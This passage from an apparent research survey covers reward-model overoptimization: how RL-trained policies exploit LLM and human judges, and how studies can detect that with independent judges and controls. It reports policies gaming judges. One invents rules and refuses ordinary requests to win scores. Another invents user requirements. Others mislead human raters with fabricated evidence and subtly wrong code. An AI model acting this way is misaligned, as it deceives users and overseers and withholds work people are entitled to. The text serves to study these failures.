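Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where GRPO gives a successful trick a larger advantage because most other answers in its group fail. The size of the advantage also explains the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, only slightly more than its 26% acceptance rate for all the starting policy's answers, so the trick brought little advantage.

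Exposure predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. In several runs the policy later switched to a second trick, usually one that the judge accepted more often. Blocking the first trick with a rule did little good, because in the two runs where the team tried it, the policy found another within 10 to 20 steps of when it had found the original.

The largest weakness is the artificial fine-tuning. Without the added tricks, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps, so nobody has shown that exposure predicts flaws that arise on their own. The method also needs a list of flaws in advance, and a larger policy may find one that is not listed.

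### Screening out and certifying

A developer can reasonably reject a reward model if it misorders the policy's own answers to the intended prompts, gives them all nearly the same score, fails in best-of-n sampling with n at or below 32, or has a known flaw to which training would be highly exposed. These failures are easy to find and likely to cause trouble in training.

Passing the tests cannot guarantee that a reward model will hold up, partly because of sample size. If a trick never appears in 4,000 answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's rate of producing it is still 0.075%. A run as long as those of Lyu and colleagues samples 76,800 answers, so at that rate the trick could appear about 58 times even if training didn't encourage it. Exploitation in their main runs began after 234 to 804 rewarded attempts, so 58 would probably be too few, but a run ten times as long could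 reach that range.

A larger sample from the starting policy would lower this bound, but it would not show what the policy will write after several hundred updates. The experimenter can repeat the tests on answers from copies of the policy saved during training, but that requires a training run. An experimenter who has a source of gold reward could also use it to score the answers from those copies and measure directly whether they are getting worse.

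## Checking the result with independent judges

A source of gold reward can show whether saved policies are giving worse answers only if it does not share the proxy's errors. If it gives high scores to the same bad answers as the proxy, the policies will seem to improve when they haven't. A study therefore needs at least one independent judge, an evaluator that no policy was optimized against and that has as little as possible in common with the proxy.

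### Why shared errors matter

The noise formula from the first section extends easily to a second judge. Let V be an answer's true quality. Split the proxy's error into a part S, which the judge shares, and a part P, which belongs to the proxy alone. The judge also has an error of its own, J:

proxy = V + S + P

judge = V + S + J.

If these quantities are independent and normally distributed, choosing answers by their proxy score gives

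true gain = proxy gain × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(S) + Var(P)]

judge's gain = proxy gain × [Var(V) + Var(S)] / [Var(V) + Var(S) + Var(P)].

Suppose true quality and the proxy's total error each have a variance of 1, so each one-point gain in proxy reward brings a half-point gain in true quality. For each one-point proxy gain, a judge that shares none of the proxy's error measures a gain of 0.5. A judge that shares half of the error variance measures 0.75, and one that shares all of it measures 1, the same as the proxy.

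The judge's own error J appears in neither formula, because optimizing the proxy cannot select for it and it averages out over enough answers. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the proxy's can therefore measure the gain correctly even if it is fairly inaccurate. Scoring more answers does not correct the measurement when the judge has the same remaining flaws as the proxy, even if that judge is more accurate overall.

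Tasks with known answers can show whether the judge shares the proxy's errors. The rate at which the two agree is less informative, because they agree both when they are right and when they make the same mistake. Suppose the proxy and the judge each misorder 10% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would misorder the same pair about 1% of the time. If they misorder the same pair 6% of the time, the judge repeats most of the proxy's mistakes. The pairs should include answers from the optimized policy, where the proxy's most harmful mistakes are likely to be.

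### Degrees of independence

The table lists possible judges from the least independent to the most.

| What differs from the proxy | Errors the judge can reveal | Errors it probably shares |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Everything the proxy learned from its data and its pretrained model |
| Half of the preference data | Quirks of particular comparisons | The raters' common biases and the pretrained model's flaws |
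| Pretrained model | Flaws of one pretrained network | Biases in the preference labels |
| Model family | Flaws that come from one developer's data and methods | Weaknesses common to language models |
| Kind of evidence | Weaknesses common to language models | For people, biases the proxy learned from raters; for exact checks, very few |

The order is only a rough guide. A judge from another model family that was trained on the proxy's own preference labels may share more errors with the proxy than a judge from the same family trained on labels from different people. Likewise, an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, offers little protection if its members share errors.

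### Splitting the preference data

An early way to get a second judge was to split the preference data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, trained one reward model on each half of their comparisons. They optimized policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second, much as researchers test a model on data it has not seen.

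The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs and against a reward model of its own size in the other. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. To give the scores a common zero point, the team subtracted the average score each test model gave to a held-out set of answers.

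The two reward models gave similar scores early in training. After about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher ones. Larger reward models were more robust. The team calls this over-optimization, but a widening gap is weaker evidence of it than a fall in the held-out score.

Bai and colleagues warn that the experiments are not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. The two halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers following the same instructions, so any bias those workers shared would appear in both halves.

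One of their other tests gives a possible example of such an error. In a set of comparisons written by people, the reward models scored a detailed but subtly inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The three comparisons that one 52-billion-parameter model got most confidently wrong all followed this pattern. If crowdworkers tend to prefer answers that sound knowledgeable, a reward model trained on either half of the data will learn the same preference, and splitting the data will not reveal the problem.

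The team also had crowdworkers compare policies from different points in training. Measured in Elo ratings, the policies improved much less than the reward model predicted. But the workers held whole conversations with the policies, whereas the reward model had scored single answers added to conversations that other models had written. Judges are much easier to compare when they all score the same answers, and a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared when the team applied the reward model to the workers' conversations.

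The split design is now mostly of historical interest, since experimenters can choose from many unrelated judges. It also trains each reward model on only half the data, which probably makes the proxy easier to overoptimize than one a developer would use. It can still serve as an easy first check. If two reward models this similar disagree about a policy, the proxy is unreliable for that policy, but if they agree, the result still needs to be checked with a less closely related judge.

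### When the gold judge has the same weakness

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with judges that differed much more from each other. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were Qwen3 models, which come from a different developer. The team used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps and tested them on 1,000 new prompts.

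The gold scores of all policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually declined, and larger judges only delayed the decline. Most of these policies ended up earning the maximum score of 9 from their training judge.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, with no decline. An experimenter looking only at the two curves would have concluded that these judges were safe to train against.

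The team then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same trick. The policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text presenting the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, although they were useless to the person asking.

The gold judge was already instructed to look for answers designed to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. The team rewrote the instructions several times, eventually targeting this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

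The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a quite different benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The exploit was less effective on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical problems, and the policy scored only 39.1% on them.

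A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored even higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It used a related trick, inventing requirements that its own answer met and adding them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

Arena-Hard was a less independent check than it might appear, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. The benchmark also allows Gemini 2.5 as the judge, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results were more stable and easier to reproduce. The results therefore don't show whether a judge from another developer would have scored these answers highly.

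### What distillation changed

The team varied how it trained the judges, and the differences may help explain why the gold scores kept rising. The successful reasoning judges were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores. Other reasoning judges had only the reinforcement learning. Agreement with the gold judge is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

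| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, without distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
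| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the undistilled 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, yet policies trained against them went in opposite directions. Agreement on a fixed set of answers evidently did not measure whatever caused this difference.

Distillation may have made the gold judge less independent. If the small judges picked up its weaknesses along with its reasoning, a policy that learned to exploit them would also have learned to exploit the gold judge. Judges trained only to match the gold judge's scores had to develop their own reasoning, so they may have had different flaws, which would explain why the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them.

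Another possibility is that distillation removed flaws that only the small judges had. Policies trained against undistilled judges may have found an easy trick that did not work on the gold judge, and had no reason to learn a harder one. Without the easy tricks, policies would have had to learn an exploit that works on many language models. The success against GPT-4.1 fits this explanation because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which weakens the evidence.

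The gold scores of policies trained against a distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters still declined, though less severely than those of policies trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. With 8-billion-parameter judges, policies got lower gold scores on average when the judges were distilled from shorter reasoning, averaging about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 980.

A crossed experiment could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would distil one judge from gpt-oss-120b and another from a different developer's model, train a policy against each, and have both teachers score both policies. If the judges inherit weaknesses specific to their teachers, each policy should score best with the teacher of the judge it was trained against. If the weakness is common to language models, both policies should score well with both teachers. Until someone runs such a test, it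 is safest not to treat a proxy's teacher as an independent judge, even when the two come from different model families.

### People who rate answers under time pressure

People reading the answers caught the exploit in that experiment, but human ratings can also rise while answers fail to improve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with known correctness on two tasks. (This is a different team from the one whose work on pairwise accuracy appeared in the previous section.)

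In the reading task, a policy based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers to each question and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

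The raters judged 250 questions for each task, did not know whether the model had written an answer before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. The policies were trained with PPO. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's verdicts about similar arguments. For the programming task, the policy was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests.

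| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how reward changes affect policies, describes the first row's result as a fall of 1.8 points in correctness. The last column counts only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column cannot be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

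Wen and colleagues checked whether a few careless raters had produced the effect. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not stopped trying. When the team trained a policy on exact correctness instead, it answered correctly more often, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

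The raters' comments suggest that, after training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence that people found more convincing. They also suggest that its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

In the programming task, the raters were not very independent of the proxy reward. The team had observed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, and designed the reward to imitate this. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people. Exact correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts. An incorrect program that passed simple tests could therefore get a high reward and also convince the people checking it.

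### How far to trust the human result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, first posted in December 2025) describes serious problems with the training setup. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the passage. Training could therefore hardly teach the policy to answer correctly, though it could still raise the reward by making answers more convincing.

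They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. They then cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as proxy reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of its prompts cut short.

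Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original team told them that limited information was part of the design, although its paper does not mention this. Their criticism makes the study poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies. It matters less for the narrower question of whether people can fail as judges, because the raters read real answers and approved more of the wrong ones.

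A human check is most useful when the readers work under better conditions than the people who supplied the proxy's training data. If those people decided quickly, the readers need more time, relevant expertise and access to sources. However, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also warn that different people can make the same mistakes, so a majority vote may not correct them.

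Readers should judge correctness separately from how much they like an answer, because satisfaction ratings alone can make a model look better when its answers have become more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but on a benchmark of marketplace conversations it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

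### An evaluation protocol

No single judge can catch every failure described so far, so a study should combine several kinds of evidence. All of it should come from the same set of answers, which the reference policy and several saved policies write in response to prompts not used in training.

A panel of three or four LLM judges from different developers can score every answer. None should come from the same family as the proxy, the policy or the model that labelled the proxy's training data. If the judges compare answers in pairs, they should see each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

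The experimenter should reserve one judge for the final evaluation. Choosing the best of 20 saved policies by a judge's scores is a mild form of best-of-n, so the winner's score from that judge will be partly luck. A judge that was not used to choose the policy, the penalty or the stopping point does not have this problem.

High agreement within the panel can be misleading when most answers are acceptable. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 answers out of 100, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90% of answers, so they would agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of the time, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

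(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Kappa still cannot tell shared insight from shared error, but it prevents a low failure rate from passing as strong agreement.

People should also read a random sample of answers without knowing which policy wrote them or how the panel scored them. If an exploit appears in 5% of answers, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the sample needs about 300 answers for the same chance. The readers should have time to check claims and should not use chatbots to do it, since that would turn the human check into another LLM judge. Casper and colleagues note in their survey that paid workers increasingly hand such tasks to chatbots.

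Having people read extra answers on which the judges disagree makes sense, as long as the analysis weights each group by its share of all answers. Suppose the judges agree on 95% of answers and disagree on 5%, and people read 100 of each. If they reject 3 of the agreed answers and 40 of the disputed ones, the estimated rejection rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 4.9%. Pooling the 200 answers without weighting would give 21.5%.

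Some of the prompts should have answers that a program can check, and neither the panel nor the readers should know which ones. These prompts measure how well the judges are working as well as how well the policy is doing. If a judge approves a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, its overall approval rate implies that

share correct = (approval rate − f) / (t − f).

In an invented example, the judge's overall approval rate rises from 60% to 66% during training. Its approval rate for correct answers (t) stays at 80%, but its approval rate for wrong answers (f) rises from 40% to 60%. The share of correct answers has therefore fallen from 50% to 30%. Without the checkable prompts used to measure t and f, the experimenter would have seen only the rise in approval and reported an improvement.

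The calculation becomes unreliable when t and f are close together, and it assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on the other prompts. But a rise in f is a warning even without the formula. About 75 wrong answers from each policy would put an increase as large as the one in the reading task, from 41% to 65%, three standard errors from zero.

The analysis should also control for length, since people and LLM judges may both prefer longer answers. For pairwise comparisons, the experimenter can fit

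log[P(win) / P(loss)] = a + b × (difference in length),

and report the win rate when the lengths are equal, which is σ(a). The raw win rate belongs beside it, because a longer answer is sometimes better for containing more useful information. This adjustment catches only one kind of exploit. The Arena-Hard scores of 90.8% and 86.2% had already gone through an adjustment for style, and the policy behind them was still cheating.

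The judges will sometimes disagree, so the experimenter needs to decide beforehand what to conclude when they do. A "fall" here means a drop of more than two standard errors from the peak, measured on prompts that were not used to locate the peak.

| LLM panel | Human readers | Exact checks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Fall or no change | Overoptimization, if proxy reward rose |
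| Rise | Fall | Any result | The panel probably shares a weakness with the proxy, so its scores do not count as gold reward |
| Rise | Rise | Fall | Correctness has fallen, and experts should check whether the answers mislead readers |
| Fall | Rise | Rise or no change | No claim of overoptimization until people have read the answers the panel marked down |
| Split | Any result | Any result | People read the disputed answers, and their verdict decides |

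Averaging the panel's scores is a poor substitute for such a rule. If three judges record a gain of 0.3 and a fourth records a loss of 0.5, the average is a gain of 0.1, yet the fourth judge may be the only one that an exploit does not work on. A single dissent is a good reason to read more answers, but it should not decide the result by itself. With four judges, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise one about 19% of the time.

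The experimenter should write down the rule, the judges and the sample sizes before seeing any scores for the optimized policies. Once the scores are known, it is too easy for experimenters to find reasons to trust whichever judge gives the result they hoped for.

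## Ruling out other explanations

Independent judges can show that a policy's answers have got worse, but not why. The training software may be faulty, the policy may have overfitted its training prompts, or only the format of the answers may have changed. Problems like these can look like overoptimization, and some can hide it.

| Other explanation | What the experimenter sees | Control |
|---|---|---|
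| Unstable training | Gold reward rises, then collapses | Repeat the run with gold reward as the target |
| Overfitting | Gold reward falls on new prompts but not on training prompts | Measure proxy reward on new prompts too |
| Sharper sampling | Gold reward rises early, as if the policy had learned something | Compare greedy and sampled accuracy |
| Format drift | Accuracy drops because the parser misses correct answers | Read answers that the parser marks wrong |
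| Length growth | Accuracy drops because answers hit the length limit | Report the share of answers cut off |
| Too few seeds | One unlucky run looks like a trend | Run several seeds and show each one |
| Choosing the peak on the reported data | A flat but noisy curve seems to fall | Find the peak on one set of prompts and measure the fall on another |

### Unstable training and overfitting

Most training systems generate answers with one program and update the policy with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this matters by comparing a standard generator with one that matches the training program exactly. Both runs used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, mathematics problems and reward.

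With the standard generator, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched generator, the model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A flaw in the reward cannot explain the difference, because the reward was the same in both cases.

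In that run the training reward fell too, whereas in overoptimization it keeps rising. But a milder fault could lower quality without visibly lowering the scores from a lenient proxy. Monitoring the KL divergence may not reveal such a fault either. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller model, the usual KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

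The most direct control is to train another policy on gold reward, keeping every other setting the same. If gold reward falls in this run as well, the training setup is at fault. If it rises or stays level, the setup can preserve quality, and the proxy is the likely cause of the original decline.

A single control run is not enough to rule out unstable training as a cause of collapse. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, first used a training recipe that did not limit the size of each gradient step. With an exact reward, one seed did not collapse, but another collapsed to a true reward of 0.401. A run with random errors in its reward collapsed to 0.083 under this recipe, but the same errors left true reward at 0.678 under a more stable one. Anyone who had seen only the control that did not collapse would have blamed the errors alone. A collapse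 may not recur even with the same seed. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a run's accuracy fell to zero, but a rerun with the same seeds trained normally.

Overfitting can produce a similar curve even when the reward is sound. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to gain administrator access on simulated Linux machines, where a program checked whether they succeeded. Under all four versions of the reward, success on new machines peaked and then fell while success in training stayed high. Scoring responses to new prompts with both the proxy and the gold reward distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization, because an overoptimized policy would still earn more proxy reward on those prompts.

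### Sharper sampling mistaken for learning

Reinforcement learning can make a policy give its most likely answer more often without changing what that answer is. Suppose a policy's most likely answer is correct on 60% of problems, but the policy gives that answer only half the time and is wrong otherwise. Its sampled answers are then correct 30% of the time. If training makes it give its most likely answer 90% of the time, sampled accuracy rises to 54%, although the policy can't solve any new problems.

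A rough check is to compare sampled accuracy with accuracy under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. In the example, greedy accuracy would be about 60% both before and after training. If sampled accuracy rises but greedy accuracy does not, that suggests sharpening.

Sharpening helps a user who receives one sampled answer, but it isn't evidence that training on the proxy enabled the policy to solve more problems. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that methods that only sharpen a model's output at inference time can compete with training on a real task reward.

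Another check is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *KARL* (2026) explains that pure sharpening should improve results at k = 1 but leave them largely unchanged at large k. In its experiments with search agents, the best score among k attempts improved at every k, so reinforcement learning evidently did more than sharpen.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 20, a difference the report calls decisive.

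### Format drift and length growth

A parser that expects one answer format can miss a large share of answers. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), a strict parser found no answer in 20% to 24% of the outputs from three versions of a model. A flexible parser missed at most one of the 1,119 outputs per version, and the advantage of one version over another depended on the parser. But a flexible rule, such as taking the last number, can pick up an unrelated number.

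Parser bugs can be hard to detect from the scores. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes one that was found during a spot check. The parser read the first answer tag in a response instead of the last, so when a model quoted its instructions before answering, the parser took the quoted tag as the answer. The bug affected at least 7,581 scored rows.

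If answers grow longer during training, the length limit may cut off more of them before the final answer. The experimenter can report how many answers this affects and repeat the evaluation with a higher limit. Adding a length penalty during training is riskier because it changes the experiment. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), even a very small length penalty on incorrect answers caused training to degenerate by step 800.

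### Seeds and the choice of peak

Different random seeds can reverse a comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified version of GRPO with the original on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, the modified version had a pass@1 of 8.6%, compared with 7.6% for the original. With two other seeds, it scored slightly lower than the original, at 8.3% against 8.4% and 8.2% against 8.7%. But it had the higher pass@256 with all three seeds, so a result can hold across seeds on one measure and not on another.

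Selecting the best checkpoint can also make an agent's success rate appear to fall when it hasn't. The study of Linux agents tested ten checkpoints per reward, each with 100 runs on new machines. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 85%, the best of ten independent readings would average about 90%, and the last would average 85%. One reported decline, from 88% to 83%, is no larger than this gap. Another, from 90% to 75%, is much harder to explain by chance.

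### A study that applies these controls

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, used most of these controls in one set of experiments. Wang directed the work, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript.

The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K. With greedy decoding, they correctly answered 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang trained them with GRPO against eight LLM judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy-judge pairs. The judges did not change during training. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its calibrated confidence that the solution was correct. Training lasted 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty.

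The table shows six of the pairs and the two controls that used correctness as the reward. Accuracy is measured with greedy decoding on the held-out problems and averaged over seeds.

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Largest gain at any reading | Share of answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.33 → 0.02 | −0.038 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.33 → 0.09 | +0.015 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
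| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.33 → 0.33 | +0.026 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| 0.5B | Correctness | 0.33 → 0.32 | +0.048 | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.61 → 0.43 | +0.037 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.61 → 0.59 | +0.030 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.61 → 0.61 | +0.034 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| 1.5B | Correctness | 0.61 → 0.65 | +0.055 | – |

Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairs for which Wang logged acceptance, but no pair gained more than 0.04 in accuracy. Taking the best of 20 to 25 readings biases the largest gain upwards, so the lack of a clear gain is more convincing.

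The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy did every step correctly except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang tested the policies trained on correctness, the gold reward, on 500 problems to check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy at all. The larger policy had gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), and Wang concludes that its flat accuracy under the judge reward was specific to that reward. The smaller policy had gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), so its flat accuracy under the judge reward may only mean that the recipe could not teach it anything within 150 steps.

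In the control, which used correctness as the reward, the smaller policy ended at 0.32, close to where it started, so the training recipe alone does not explain why it dropped to 0.09 or 0.02 with weak judges. The evidence about strong judges is less clear, because the larger policy ended at 0.61 with the strongest judge and 0.65 with the correctness reward, a difference barely larger than the standard error of a single measurement.

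Each policy also had only two control runs. The intervals come from resampling test problems, so they mostly reflect uncertainty about the problems, not the seeds. The changes for the smaller policy's two seeds were −0.008 and +0.052. An interval based on those two numbers alone would be 0.022 ± 0.38, which is too wide to show even the direction of the change.

Accuracy on training answers rose and then fell in most pairs, much like the classic overoptimization curve. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.74. Wang compared sampled and greedy accuracy on the held-out problems after 50 steps to find out whether the policy had learned anything.

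| Policy and reward | Gain in sampled accuracy | Gain in greedy accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Qwen2.5 3B judge | +0.13 | +0.004 (−0.054 to 0.062) |
| 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B judge | +0.23 | +0.035 (−0.024 to 0.094) |

Most of the early rise was therefore sharpening. Runs with correctness as the reward showed the same pattern at step 50, so the sharpening came from the training recipe, not from exploiting the judge. The larger policy also learned a little, as its sampled accuracy on problems that greedy decoding got wrong rose from 0.116 to 0.216.

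Wang's first parser required a marker before the final answer, and some policies stopped writing the marker. With the strongest judge, two of the smaller policy's four seeds would have had accuracies of 0.01 and 0.06 under this parser. Accuracy did not fall under a more lenient parser, which took the last number when the marker was missing, and Wang rescored the early runs with that parser.

An AI agent and Wang then read 300 answers that the lenient parser had marked wrong and the judge had accepted. Seventeen were correct, and in each of these another number followed the answer, as in "240 oysters in 2 hours". Twelve of the 17 came from one pair. The audit supports treating most such answers as wrong, although they did not check for wrong answers that the parser had marked correct.

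Answer length did not explain the judges' mistakes either. Answers usually grew longer during training, but in 11 of the 12 pairs the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't. In the remaining pair, both kinds of wrong answer were about the same length.

Wang declines to call the results overoptimization in the sense used by Gao and colleagues, where optimizing the proxy first improves true performance and then reduces it. Greedy accuracy never detectably improved, so the results don't fit that pattern. The judges already accepted many wrong answers before training, and the policies learned to produce more of them. The runs in which accuracy fell as acceptance rose still meet the first section's definition of overoptimization, which doesn't require an initial improvement.

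### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang's main question was whether exploitation depends on the judge itself or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. To measure judge quality, Wang used AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap was

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's starting accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)].

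The outcome was the fooled fraction,

(current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate),

where the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A value of 0 means that the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. Its average over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau, measures how deeply the policy exploited the judge.

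Better judges had lower plateaus. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between capability gap and plateau was −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero, so 12 pairs were too few to tell the two explanations apart. Pairs also shared judges and policies, so these intervals are too narrow.

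The timing of exploitation gives some evidence against the gap explanation. The gap was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. If a wider gap protected the judge, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge as the larger policy did. Instead, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps for the smaller policy, compared with 90 for the larger one.

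Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size also differed between families. With the smaller policy, the plateaus for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Policy size had mixed effects, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that it had almost no effect.

Wang also compared how well eight candidate statistics predicted the plateaus of eight existing pairs. The best was a measure of how the judge's scores relate to correctness, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the plateaus, compared with 0.76 for AUC. As a blind test, Wang then fixed the formula for this measure in a file before training against three new judges. The measure ordered two of the three pairs of new judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. The test was inconclusive, since random guessing would get the full order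 right one time in six.

Many of the exploits, but not all, failed against a judge from another model family. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The Llama judge was fooled by at most 5% of the answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, and by 7% to 36% of those that had fooled the two stronger ones.

The study ran only two to four seeds per pair, all on one task with one recipe. The policies were very small, the judges did not reason before answering, and there was no KL penalty. The only judge smaller than its policy also came from a different model family and used a different prompt format, so the study provides little evidence about how a weak judge would fare against a stronger policy.

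### Why planting a flaw gives better evidence

When Wang replaced one judge with another, the judge's size, training data and mistakes all changed at once. The gold-reward control can show that a judge caused a fall in accuracy, but not which of its flaws was responsible. To identify the flaw, an experimenter can do one run with an exact reward and another with the same reward altered in one known way. Any consistent difference between the two runs must then come from that change.

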